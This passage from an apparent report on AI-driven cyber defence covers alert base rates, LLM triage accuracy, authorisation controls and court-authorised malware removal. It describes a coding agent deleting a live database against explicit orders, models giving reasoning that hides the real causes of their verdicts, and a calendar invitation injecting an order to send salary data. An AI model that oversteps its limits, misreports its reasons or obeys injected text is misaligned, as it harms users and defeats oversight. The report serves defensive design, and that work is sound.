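P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ (P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I))

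P(I) is the base rate, the share of all events that belong to intrusions. P(A | I) is the detection rate. P(A | not I) is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that raise an alert. The part before the division sign measures true alerts, and the part after measures all alerts.

Axelsson imagined a small site that logs 1,000,000 events a day, 20 of which come from intrusions, so P(I) is 0.00002. Suppose that the detector flags 99% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 19.8 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 2% of its alerts are true. The table repeats the calculation for other false-positive rates.

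| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 19.8 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19.8 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 19.8 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 19.8 | 66% |

The false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate, and it has to be extremely low because harmless events outnumber malicious ones by about 50,000 to one. A detector that caught every malicious event would stay at about 2% in the second row, while one that caught only 70% would still reach 58% in the last.

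Axelsson worried mainly about the person watching the alarms. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm at all by the time half of its warnings were false. Automation changes the danger, because software keeps acting on alerts however many are false. A system that isolated a machine at every alert in the second row would make about 1,000 mistakes a day.

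The figure of 20 malicious events was an assumption, but later measurements also suggest that real attacks are a tiny share of the events a SOC monitors. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of a working SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, and 27% were failed attempts. In another 49%, the rule had correctly matched the activity it described, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. More accurate rules would do little to reduce that 49%, because a person or software needs information about the business reason to recognise those alerts as harmless.

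Combining evidence can also greatly reduce false positives. In Canale's simulation, rules applied to each event separately caught 73% of attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. Software that pooled signals about linked people, devices and services caught 71% with 19 false positives a day. The pooling relies on the inventory to show which person goes with which device.

### How accurate AI triage is

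Triage by a language model is a second test of the alerts that detectors raise. Results published in 2025 and 2026 show that it can remove most false positives, but often dismisses real attacks in the process.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of specialised agents on investigations from working SOCs. It reports a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with tools and 29.8% for a single model without them. The paper calculates this rate on alerts that the system judged to need no action, where wrong verdicts would normally count as missed attacks, so the comparison between the three designs is probably more useful than the rates themselves.

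In Canale's tests, Gemini 4, a current model, cut false positives from 32.7 a day to 3.3, but it also dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had caught. Canale then improved the earlier stages and added fixed rules that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, however the model classified them. Over three simulated periods, this version had 5.8 false positives a day, and the model missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its classification. Over three new periods, it missed four of 23. The whole pipeline detected only 17% of attacks of types excluded from tuning. All the tests used a simulated network with nearly perfect logging, and Canale describes the positive results as best cases.

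Tsegai and colleagues report the lowest error rates, for AIDA, which has separate agents challenge and judge each proposed verdict. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and wrongly escalated 1.2% of the 1,022 harmless alerts. Their five ordinary designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of attack alerts.

AIDA's results are impressive, but Axelsson's arithmetic applies to them too. In this benchmark, 18% of the alerts came from the attack. With the same error rates in a queue where only 2% of alerts were real, as in the second row of the table, a little over 60% of the alerts AIDA escalated would be real. Also, 220 of the benchmark's 225 attack alerts came from automated scanning of websites. Only two came from the intruder gaining administrator rights, which is much closer to the moment when a defender would want to cut someone off, and AIDA missed one of them. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA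 as support for human analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions. A wrongly escalated alert wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, so an error rate that is acceptable for escalation may be far too high for isolation. Whoever authorises the system has to set the threshold for isolation.

### What operators need to see

An operator needs to know what action the system proposes, the evidence for it, which assets it would affect, how uncertain the system is and, afterwards, what happened. For the clerk's laptop, a useful notice would identify the laptop and its owner and include the log entries behind the alert and a warning that payroll depends on the laptop. It would also show that the system had found no list of approved scripts to check against.

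The form of an assistant's evidence can affect whether analysts use it. When Banstola and colleagues offered their assistant to a university's analysts, they used it on only three tickets in the first four weeks. Its written summaries of the lookups were correct, but one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then changed the software to attach a screenshot of each source page, which the text-only model could not have invented. The analysts used the assistant on another 105 tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of them. This was not a controlled comparison, but the analysts' reasoning seems sound, because screenshots let them see the source without repeating the lookup, which was the only way to check a written summary.

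The analysts trusted the assistant's evidence more than its judgement. They kept at least some of its text in 91% of the 108 tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Of the 70 tickets that the assistant had not judged harmless, they deleted its recommended action from 34, and they never added an action of their own. In two of the 34, the action had already been taken, which the assistant evidently didn't know. The analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant and had read its conclusions, so their decisions are not an independent measure of its accuracy. But an agent authorised to carry out its own recommendations would have taken many actions that experienced staff thought unnecessary.

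Uncertainty is harder to display, because a confidence score written by a model may mean little. Some of the small models that Canale trained reported 0.9 confidence in every answer, because every training example used that number. In one case that Tsegai and colleagues summarise, an agent reported 0.95 confidence that someone's mail program was an attacker. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability of the model's verdict, calibrated on alerts with known answers, instead of having the model write a score, but did not test this. Even when a model expresses real uncertainty, people may remove it, as the university's analysts did in 26 tickets before filing the report.

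### Stated reasons and real causes

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out the factors that actually determined an action, so showing it to the operator may not explain why the system acted.

Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that someone thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models acknowledged such hints less than 20% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes more direct evidence, in which Anthropic researchers traced the computation inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had made up a plausible argument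 for an answer it was given, and the argument did not match the computation that produced the answer.

A triage agent could do the same. It might dismiss an alert because another product had labelled it "low severity", then write a convincing paragraph about the user's normal login history. An analyst who checked the login history would find it accurate, but would not learn that the agent had dismissed the alert because of the label.

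Written reasoning may still have some value as evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, although models can keep producing reasoning after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with the model and the task, and that a model can appear faithful while omitting key factors. Much of this research used test questions and models from 2024 and 2025, so it is uncertain how far it applies to current security agents. If it does apply, it suggests that the reasoning behind a long investigation across several machines deserves more trust than the paragraph attached to a quick verdict.

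Asking an agent to review its own reasons is a poor way to correct its decisions. Tsegai and colleagues tried two designs for this. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right decisions to wrong ones, and the other corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong ones. In AIDA, the reviewing agents see the proposed verdict and the evidence but not the first agent's private reasoning. They overturned 31 verdicts, all of which had been wrong.

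Analysts can check the evidence a model cites more easily than its reasons. In Canale's tests, none of the models' answers cited an event that was missing from the data. The models still dismissed real attacks, but an analyst could have looked at the same events and disagreed. Another option is to have a fixed rule make the decision instead of the model, so that the rule is also the true explanation of the decision. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes Argos, a system in which a language model writes readable rules for spotting unusual measurements. Fixed rules are less flexible, however, and Argos itself only detects and explains anomalies.

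### Checking that the attacker's access has ended

A success message from the management server shows only that the server processed a command. The intruder may still have access, which can easily happen with user accounts.

When someone signs in to an application, it usually gives their browser a token, which the browser sends with every later request so that the user doesn't have to type the password again. Disabling the account prevents new sign-ins, but an application that checks only the token will keep serving an intruder who already has one until it expires or someone revokes it. The FBI therefore advises organisations to find out in advance who can revoke tokens and who can end open sessions in each important application. Responders should also check where else the account signed in, what it changed, and whether the intruder obtained credentials used by programs, since these keep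 working after every human session has ended.

The guidance describes a simple test. Someone signs in with a practice account and leaves the session open, then a responder disables the account. New sign-ins to that account should fail and the open session should end, without interrupting other users.

In a real incident, a defence system can't just wait to see whether more alerts arrive. It needs positive evidence that the intruder no longer has access, such as a list of live sessions from the application itself or a failed attempt to reach the isolated laptop from another machine. Axelsson's formula shows that the absence of an alert is very reassuring on an ordinary day mostly because intrusions are so rare. Once an intruder has been inside a machine, an intrusion there is no longer unlikely. If there is an even chance that the intruder kept a second way in, and the monitoring would notice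 its use 70% of the time, there is still about a 23% chance that the intruder has access when the monitoring stays silent.

The defence system also has to confirm that its action did not break anything else. The FBI suggests choosing one everyday task on each essential service, such as a customer paying a bill, and repeating it after every protective change. For each affected system, the organisation should be able to show when the protection took effect and that the task still worked. If it can't, a named person should be responsible for the problem, with a time set for the next check.

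## Authorising actions in advance

A cyber defence system may need to isolate a finance laptop at two in the morning, when the person entitled to decide whether payroll can go down is usually asleep. If the system has to wake her first, the intruder can keep working until she answers. If it doesn't have to, someone has already let software decide whether to interrupt payroll. She can avoid both problems by giving the system standing authority in advance, which is permission to take named actions under named conditions without asking again.

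### Who decides what

The FBI's *Countershift 01*, the December 2026 guide that includes the practice-account test, is largely about settling such decisions early. It belongs to a 90-day campaign that, as Mboizi reports in *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (2026), urges security teams to decide who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services. The FBI suggests starting with one essential service and dividing the decisions about it in three:

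- Some protections act automatically once predefined conditions hold. A customer portal might limit repeated requests, for example, or software might revoke a compromised credential.
- The on-call responder takes other actions on standing authority, such as disabling an account or restricting a remote connection.
- Any action that could interrupt the service stays with the person who has authority over it, often called the service owner.

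Service owners also make many of their decisions in advance. The FBI wants them to write down the conditions under which they would take the service offline, such as confirmed attacker control of the systems that run it, data theft in progress or a risk to safety. They also name someone to make the decision when nobody can reach them. During an incident, the decision-maker then only has to judge whether the conditions hold.

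An organisation may already have authorised more defensive action than it realises, or less. The FBI recommends checking whether each existing protection will act or only send an alert, and asking the security provider which actions it will never take without approval.

Automatic protections should start narrow and reversible, and cover only systems on which the organisation has tested them. Each needs a review time and a decision on whether it expires automatically or stays until someone confirms that the risk has passed. The organisation can also restrict a service instead of shutting it down, for example by admitting only known users or approved networks. For some industrial and safety systems, this is safer than a full stop.

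User accounts are harder, because disabling the wrong one can stop important work, while waiting to confirm misuse gives the attacker time. The FBI advises agreeing beforehand which signs justify acting at once, such as a user reporting a sign-in prompt they didn't start. In its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA likewise tells organisations to designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions".

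### How much time there is

The FBI justifies all this with figures on the speed of attacks. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. One security firm found that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached. Another firm found that data theft began within 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated that year. It also reported that attackers start scanning for a new vulnerability 15 minutes after its announcement.

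These figures are a strong argument against long chains of approval, but a weaker one for letting software act alone. Twenty-nine minutes is enough for a responder who is awake and has the authority to disable an account, but not for one who has to find a manager, who then has to find the service owner. The 15-minute figure concerns scanning, which comes before a break-in. So the figures support standing authority for people at least as well as they support it for machines. The case for software rests more on intrusions that are much faster than average, and on the FBI's observation that a small group can now attack many organisations at once.

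### Checking one action

A written permission is useful only if something checks each action against it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, argues that this check should happen when an agent tries to use a tool. On this view, a model can only propose isolating a laptop, and separate software, called a policy enforcement point, allows or refuses the action.

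Suppose the company has given its defence agent standing authority to isolate staff laptops. The table compares the request to isolate the payroll clerk's laptop with an invented permission of this kind. Such permissions can also be written in formal notations that software can read.

| What the check covers | What the permission allows | The request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The registered isolation agent only | Passes |
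| Action | Cutting a laptop off from the network, but not wiping it | Passes |
| Target | Staff laptops, but not servers | Passes |
| Time | Any hour, except for finance laptops in the two days before payday | Fails |
| Data sensitivity | Isolating machines that hold personal data, but not copying the data | Passes |
| Confidence | At least a 60% chance that the attack is real | Passes |
| Rate | Five isolations in ten minutes | Passes |
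| Number of machines | Twenty laptops isolated at once | Passes |

A single failure stops the automatic action and sends the request to the on-call responder. Whoever wrote the permission knew about payroll, so the agent didn't need that information.

Sensitive data can be a reason for or against an action. If a laptop holds many salary records, there is good reason to isolate it quickly, since theft would do more harm. There is also reason to restrict what the agent collects as evidence, because a copy of the laptop's memory might contain those records.

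The limits on rate and number protect against mistakes that look reasonable one at a time. If a faulty detection rule flags every laptop in the building, the decision to isolate each one may pass all the other checks. Such limits would also have slowed Welchia. But an intruder who knows the limit could set off false alerts until the agent reaches it, then attack somewhere else. The agent must therefore call in a person when it reaches the limit.

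Surapani and colleagues compare six places where an agent's action can be checked before it is carried out, and find a consistent trade-off. Software next to the model has access to the task and the reasoning, but an agent may be able to bypass it. Software at the machine or service that carries out the order is harder to bypass, but may receive only a valid credential and a command. They recommend using several layers. The limit on how many laptops agents can isolate belongs at the management server, because it receives orders from every agent. If ten agents each kept their own count of five, together they could isolate fifty laptops.

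An instruction in the agent's prompt cannot replace these controls. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit order to change nothing. The vendor responded by separating development from live data, improving recovery and adding a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* (Turner) reports that in August 2026 Britain's NCSC warned that an agent on a long task can lose important constraints when software compresses its earlier context, and told organisations not to rely on prompting alone.

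### Orders from untrusted text

Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The agent proposes to look up the salary and then send the email. The enforcement point refuses both actions because the user delegated only the reading of a calendar and the proposals came from text that an outsider wrote. It can therefore refuse them without recognising the instruction as malicious.

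The limit on what the user delegated works well for a defence agent, but the rule about outsiders' text doesn't. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an agent that has read untrusted content should lose its authority to make changes until something reauthorises it. A defence agent reads untrusted content constantly, because attackers partly control what appears in the telemetry. Under a strict version of the rule, it could never act without asking. It therefore has to rely more on the limits on action, target, rate and number than a calendar assistant would.

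### Seven requirements, and permission that can end mid-task

From the 89 sources they reviewed, Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements for authorising agents:

- Attributability: each action traces back through a verified chain of agents to a person.
- Explicit delegation: the permission names the operations, resources, recipients, period and purpose, and how far an agent may pass it on.
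- Attenuation: no agent passes on more authority than it received.
- Aggregation bounds: the permission limits what an agent may learn by combining sources that it may read separately.
- Temporal validity: the permission ends when the task ends or changes, even if a token has time left.
- Runtime enforcement: an independent control can refuse or alter each action before it takes effect.
- Tamper-resistant audit: the records survive attempts to change them and identify the people responsible.

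They don't claim that the list is complete, and they found no existing mechanism that provides more than partial aggregation bounds. That gap concerns information, and a defence agent's actions are much easier to bound because a server can count the laptops the agent has isolated.

Temporal validity is hard to enforce when permission is withdrawn partway through a task. In one of the paper's examples, a user cancels while an agent is booking a flight. The agent should immediately lose its authority to charge the card, even though its credentials may still be valid. Similarly, suppose the payroll clerk phones at ten past two to explain her script, and the responder withdraws the agent's permission to isolate finance machines. By then the agent may have a token with four minutes left, a second agent working on part of the task and an isolation order waiting in a queue. The withdrawal has to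 reach all of them, but Surapani and colleagues found no standard mechanism for this.

The six agencies recommend a central check at every request. Inside one organisation, this would solve most of the problem, because the waiting order would fail the check when its turn came.

Surapani and colleagues suggest that an organisation with a single agent and a fixed set of tools can start with attributability, enforcement and audit, and add the other requirements later, because authority passes through few people or systems in such a setup. That seems right for an agent that books flights, but the ability to withdraw permission seems urgent from the first day for an agent that disconnects machines, because even a single agent can do a lot of damage with an outdated permission.

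They also applied the requirements to existing products. Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform checks permissions on every call, which they count as a strength. But when one agent calls another, the second works under a general role's permissions, which aren't narrowed to the user's task. A triage agent with a small job could therefore call an isolation agent with wide powers.

### When acting is cheaper than asking

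The table's confidence limit of 60% was arbitrary. Decision theory has a standard way to choose one. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, C the cost of acting wrongly and L the loss from waiting for approval while a real attack continues. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it does unnecessary harm only if there is no attack. Waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting without asking is therefore cheaper when

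p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose, for illustration, that waiting during a real attack would lose the company £90,000 and that wrongly isolating an ordinary laptop would cost £10,000. The software should then isolate the laptop if the probability of an attack is above 10% (10,000 ÷ 100,000), even if a false alarm is more likely. If the machine controls a production line and wrongly isolating it would cost £810,000, the threshold rises to 90% (810,000 ÷ 900,000).

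The same evidence can therefore justify isolating one machine but not another. In one row of the table based on Axelsson's example, 17% of alerts were real. Software could isolate the ordinary laptop on such an alert alone, but would have to ask before isolating the production line.

L is the loss from waiting for an answer, which may be far smaller than the loss from the whole attack. If a responder always answers within two minutes, L might fall to £5,000, and the threshold for the ordinary laptop would rise from 10% to 67%. A company with a well-staffed SOC should therefore let its software do less on its own than a company where nobody answers until morning.

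The rule also assumes that isolation stops the loss completely. If isolation would prevent only half of the £90,000 loss, the threshold rises to 18%. The rule further assumes that the person would have made the right decision. If tired responders approve most actions anyway, the formula overstates the value of waiting for them.

The hardest input to estimate is p, because models' confidence scores are unreliable and an intruder can plant false evidence. The formula also treats each action separately. Wrongly isolating one laptop may cost £10,000, but wrongly isolating a thousand at once could close the company, which would cost far more than a thousand separate mistakes. The system therefore needs the limits on the rate and number of actions as well as the threshold.

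### Approval, supervision and no live review

The NCSC's August advice distinguishes three degrees of human involvement. With a person in the loop, the agent waits for approval before it acts. With a person on the loop, the agent acts while someone monitors it and can intervene. With people out of the loop, it runs without human review. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August and notes that formal guidance will replace it.

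If the company requires an analyst's approval, the clerk's laptop stays connected until the analyst answers. If the analyst supervises instead, the laptop goes offline at once, and she can reconnect it when she sees the payday warning. With no live review, the laptop also goes offline at once, but the company learns of the problem when the clerk complains.

The value of supervision depends on the action. Isolating a machine takes about a second, so a supervisor will rarely stop it in time but can reverse it afterwards, which is good enough for a laptop. If the agent wipes the disk instead, the supervisor cannot reverse it. Supervising a fast, irreversible action therefore protects the first machine no better than having no review, although the supervisor may be able to stop the agent before it acts on the next one.

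The NCSC recommends basing the degree of human involvement on the consequences of unexpected behaviour. For higher-risk uses, it advises keeping human oversight as well as technical controls, with named people or groups responsible for what the agent does. Before deployment, the organisation should write down what is and isn't part of the agent's job, including "red lines" the agent must not cross, and when the agent should stop and ask.

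Turner also reports a suggestion to run AI agents during office hours at first, then extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have worked. This general advice is sound for defence agents too, even though they are most useful when the office is empty. Starting in office hours lets staff learn how often the agent would isolate the wrong laptop while they are there to notice a mistake within minutes.

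### Approval fatigue

There is a good case for having a person approve each action. Analysts often have information that the software lacks. In Banstola and colleagues' study, university analysts deleted nearly half of the actions their assistant recommended. An approver can also ask a colleague or phone the clerk.

But these benefits depend on the approver paying attention, and there is strong evidence that people stop doing so when the machine is usually right. Ghanem cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that experts as well as novices became complacent about automation, and that training did little to prevent it. People became vigilant again when the machine's reliability varied. This is a problem for defenders, because the better the agent gets, the less its approvers will check. Ghanem also describes a separate study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code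 than those without one, and were more likely to think their code was secure.

A high volume of requests makes it even harder for reviewers to pay attention. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Axelsson's small site would produce about 1,020 alerts a day. If each alert led to a request that took two minutes to review, the reviews would take 34 hours a day. Reviewers would develop the consent fatigue that NIST warns about before they reached that total.

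Surapani and colleagues argue that asking only "allow this action?" is inadequate even for an attentive person, because it doesn't show what they are approving. They would show the operation, the target, the sources that influenced the request and the authority behind it, and let the person approve once, narrow the action or refuse. They would reserve such requests for consequential decisions, but consider how often to ask an open research question. People approve mechanically when they are asked too often, but if they are asked too rarely, the question may come after an irreversible step.

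Ghanem adds measures to keep the reviewing analysts independent. They would record their own judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, and would sometimes receive deliberate errors to catch. The organisation would compare how often analysts overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. For example, an analyst who has approved the last 2,000 requests from an agent that is wrong in 5% of cases has evidently not been reviewing them.

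Ghanem goes further and predicts that, at high volume, people would catch more errors by carefully auditing a sample of automatic actions than by approving every one. The earlier work on complacency suggests this is right, but nobody has tested it directly. The drawback is that an audit finds the wrongly isolated laptop only after the clerk has lost her evening, so auditing a sample makes much more sense when errors are easy to correct.

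### Conditions for more autonomy

*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual article from July 2026, offers the most detailed rules in this literature for deciding which actions need approval. Ghanem's scale runs from L0 to L4 and differs from the four levels in Shahriar and colleagues' survey. At L0 a person does the work, and at L1 the machine only advises. At L2 a person approves each action before the machine takes it. At L3 the machine acts within an "action envelope", a set of actions and limits that an accountable person has authorised in advance, while someone can veto or halt it. At L4 the machine acts, and people learn about it afterwards or not at all.

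Five properties of an action determine the highest level allowed: how much harm it would do if wrong, how easily someone can undo it, whether it is too urgent for human review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can shape the information it is based on. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important. The article applies the rules to four defensive actions.

| Defensive action | Highest level | What makes it acceptable |
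|---|---|---|
| Adding context to alerts, removing duplicates and ranking them | L4 | Nothing on the network changes, and someone audits the ranking |
| Blocking a source or slowing a session | L3 | The block expires by itself, with rate limits and checks on a sample |
| Isolating a production machine | L3, or L2 without tested automatic restoration | Limits on the possible harm |
| Retraining a detection model on new data | L2, after the accountable owner agrees | An independent party evaluates the result |

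Ghanem argues that more autonomy is justified when the action is reversible, someone has measured an independent check on it, and the decision can't wait for a competent reviewer. The case is stronger if there are too many actions for people to review properly or if delay benefits the attacker. Only people may change the envelope itself, disable a control or accept the remaining risk. For example, a defence agent could propose a higher limit on isolations but could not set it.

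A second AI model may not meet the condition about independent checks, because it may miss the same things as the first. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio: the share of the agent's errors that the reviewing model misses, divided by the share it misses of errors from other sources. If those shares are 30% and 10%, the ratio is 3, and the reviewer is much less useful than its general record suggests. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two fail independently. Ghanem cites a 2026 study of twelve models in which programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Buying the reviewer from a different vendor is therefore not enough, although it may help.

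Software can achieve a lot alone when there is a good independent check on its work. In the final of DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, where the rules banned human help, the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced acceptable patches for 68% of those they found. However, mistakes in the competition could not interrupt a live service such as payroll, as they could in a working organisation.

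The rules are not fully consistent. Ghanem describes reversibility as the defining property of actions inside an envelope, but one route to L3 allows an urgent, irreversible action if an independent check exists. Full autonomy is supposed to require information that an adversary can't easily shape, but Ghanem would let software sort alerts without review, even though attackers partly determine what those alerts contain. An intruder who got a real alert discarded as a duplicate could do serious harm without changing anything on the network.

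Ghanem's rules also conflict with the cost threshold. If an action falls outside the envelope and can't wait for approval, Ghanem would not let the machine take it, while the formula would allow it at a high enough p. For actions like wiping a server, Ghanem's approach looks safer, because the formula depends on estimates that are least reliable when the damage is large and permanent. But this approach means accepting that some attacks will succeed while the software waits.

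### Microsoft's attack disruption

Automatic containment is already available commercially. Microsoft Defender, a widely used set of security tools, includes a feature called automatic attack disruption. Appel, who writes a technical blog on Microsoft security, describes it as working in three stages. The software first combines signals from devices, email, accounts and applications to establish with confidence that an attack is under way. It then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and finally acts against them.

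Microsoft says that it keeps the share of correct detections for containment actions at 99% or higher, based on production data. Its security blog gives the same figure for isolating devices. According to the blog, isolation blocks a workstation's external connections but leaves its link to the security service open, and customers can choose other services to keep running.

Ninety-nine per cent is a very cautious threshold. Under the cost rule, it would be right for a machine where a wrong isolation would do 99 times as much harm as waiting. Microsoft doesn't know what each customer's laptops are for, which may be a good reason for such caution. However, an average of 99% over many actions can include individual actions with much weaker evidence. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks the software leaves alone, since a system can achieve high precision by acting only in obvious cases.

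Customers give the permission through settings. According to a 2024 version of the documentation, Microsoft recommends the "Full" automation level for groups of devices. The "Semi" level also lets attack disruption act without manual approval, although its name suggests that a person has to approve each action. To prevent automatic containment, an administrator has to select "no automated response". Asking the FBI's question about existing protections should reveal this kind of mismatch.

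Administrators can also exclude user accounts and other assets. Microsoft advises against doing so because exclusions weaken the protection, and allows only people with the Security Administrator role or higher to make them. This restriction fits poorly with the FBI's division of decisions, because a head of payroll who knows which laptop must stay online this week has to persuade a security administrator to exclude it. The exclusion list also needs protection, since an intruder who read it would know which accounts the software won't touch. If the software contains the wrong device or account, staff can release it from a console, as Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains.

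All the published results come from Microsoft, the vendor. In an early private trial, it counted 38 disrupted attacks at 27 organisations, all of them business email compromise, a type of fraud that uses hijacked or imitated work accounts. Cyber Security News later reported Microsoft's figure of about 35,000 disrupted incidents a month. If each involved one action and exactly 99% were correct, about 350 actions a month would affect something harmless. The benefits may well outweigh those errors across all of Microsoft's customers, but not for a person wrongly affected, such as the payroll clerk.

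The same article repeats a claim that the likelihood of successful encryption attacks on customers fell by 300%, which is impossible because a likelihood can't fall by more than 100%. The count of disrupted incidents is more believable, but it doesn't show how far each attack would have gone if the software had waited for a person.

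## Acting outside the defender's own network

Suppose the logs show that the intruder on the finance laptop connected from an address outside the company. The defence agent can block that address, because the block takes effect on the company's own equipment. The agent might also be able to break into the machine at that address and shut it down, perhaps through the same flaw the intruder used, but that machine probably belongs to another victim.

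Attackers hide by sending their traffic through other people's equipment. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* describes how state-sponsored hackers broke into routers in homes and small offices and linked them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. If the company's intruder came through a dental practice's router, hitting back would mean attacking the practice. The defending agent has no inventory of the practice's equipment, so it can't tell whether the phones and the card reader depend on the router. Nobody at the practice has agreed to the action, and the company's head of payroll, who can authorise an interruption to payroll, has no authority to approve one there.

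### How far an action reaches

Defenders can do a good deal without touching a stranger's machine.

| Action | Where it takes effect | Who can authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Planting decoys or blocking an address | The defender's own network | The organisation |
| Asking a provider to warn or disconnect a customer | The provider's network | The provider |
| Seizing a domain name | Wherever people or programs use the name | Usually a court |
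| Secretly reading data on a stranger's computer | The stranger's computer | The owner, or a state using legal powers |
| Deleting or changing software on a stranger's computer | The stranger's computer | The owner, or a state using legal powers |

Asking a provider for help is slower than counterattacking, and the provider may refuse. But the provider knows which customer had the address at the time of the attack, and its contract with that customer usually lets it act. Seizing a domain can cut hijacked machines off from their controller without anyone having to access those machines.

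The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes an operation in November that combined several measures against the Gootloader malware. The department removed the malware from more than 100 servers and seized the US domain names that criminals used to deliver and control it. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, worked with internet providers and response teams to find infected systems and notify their owners. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, so direct removal reached only a small fraction of them.

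### Removal with a warrant

US law makes it a crime to knowingly send a program or command and thereby intentionally damage a "protected computer" without authorisation. Under the definitions quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, practically any computer on the internet is protected, and "damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. The wording of the offence has no exception for good motives.

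When the FBI is investigating the same offence, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows a judge to issue one warrant for remote searches of computers in many places, provided the damaged computers are in at least five judicial districts. The malware counts as evidence and as an instrument of the hackers' crime, so the FBI may seize it, which in practice means deleting it.

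The FBI used this power in April 2021. Hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, and left behind web shells, which are scripts that let them return. Owners removed thousands of these after Microsoft disclosed the problem in March, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. The FBI thought most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove them, because the files were hard to find and some owners lacked the skill. It therefore copied the web shells as evidence and deleted them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant* (2021), the FBI had first tested the deletion on its own server, where nothing else changed, and had briefed an outside expert on the code.

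The FBI (2021) warned owners that the operation had neither patched the flaws nor looked for other malware. The warrant didn't allow the FBI to change how the servers worked. That limit was sensible because a patch can break a mail server, but owners who did nothing still had the flaw that had let the hackers in.

Notifying the servers' owners was also awkward. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021) explains that the FBI would email owners whose contact details were public and ask internet providers to pass the message on to the rest. An unexpected FBI email about a hacked server resembles a phishing attempt, so the public announcement probably helped owners trust the message.

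In January 2025, the US Department of Justice announced a larger operation to remove PlugX, malware that lets hackers control Windows computers and steal files. French police had gained access to a server that controlled one version of it, and Sekoia.io, a French security company, had identified a command that made the malware delete itself. The FBI tested the command and found that it didn't affect legitimate files or functions. Whenever an infected machine contacted the server, the FBI and the French police could request its internet address and, if the machine was in the United States, send the command. The department's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks.

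Owners learned about the removal of PlugX from their computers afterwards, through their internet providers. The FBI had asked the court for the delay because publicity would have given the hackers time to change the malware. The warrant did not cover the owners' files or other software. This version of PlugX also spreads through USB devices. The authorised steps cleaned only the computer, so an infected memory stick could presumably reinfect it.

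An FBI operation in April 2026 went further by changing settings as well as deleting things. Russian military intelligence had altered TP-Link routers in homes and small offices to send some users to fake versions of real sites, where they gave up their passwords. The FBI restored the settings and closed the hackers' original way in. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* reports that the government had tested the commands extensively on the affected hardware and firmware, and that owners could reverse the changes with the reset button. The routers were in more than 23 states, but MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that officials didn't say how many routers were affected.

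The PlugX warrants closely resemble standing authority. The judge allowed the FBI to send one specified command to any US machine that contacted the server and answered, at any hour for 14 days, instead of approving a list of computers. Software could act on such a permission without further approval. The FBI had to return to court for each extension, and by December 2024 it was reporting how many addresses had received the command. The Welchia worm also removed malware from strangers' machines, but its author had no such permission and no way to stop it.

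But warrants are too slow to contain an intrusion in progress. The 2021 warrant took effect more than five weeks after Microsoft's announcement, whereas the security firm CrowdStrike found that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first machine. Warrants are better suited to cleaning up a known infection with a tested command.

### Private "hack back"

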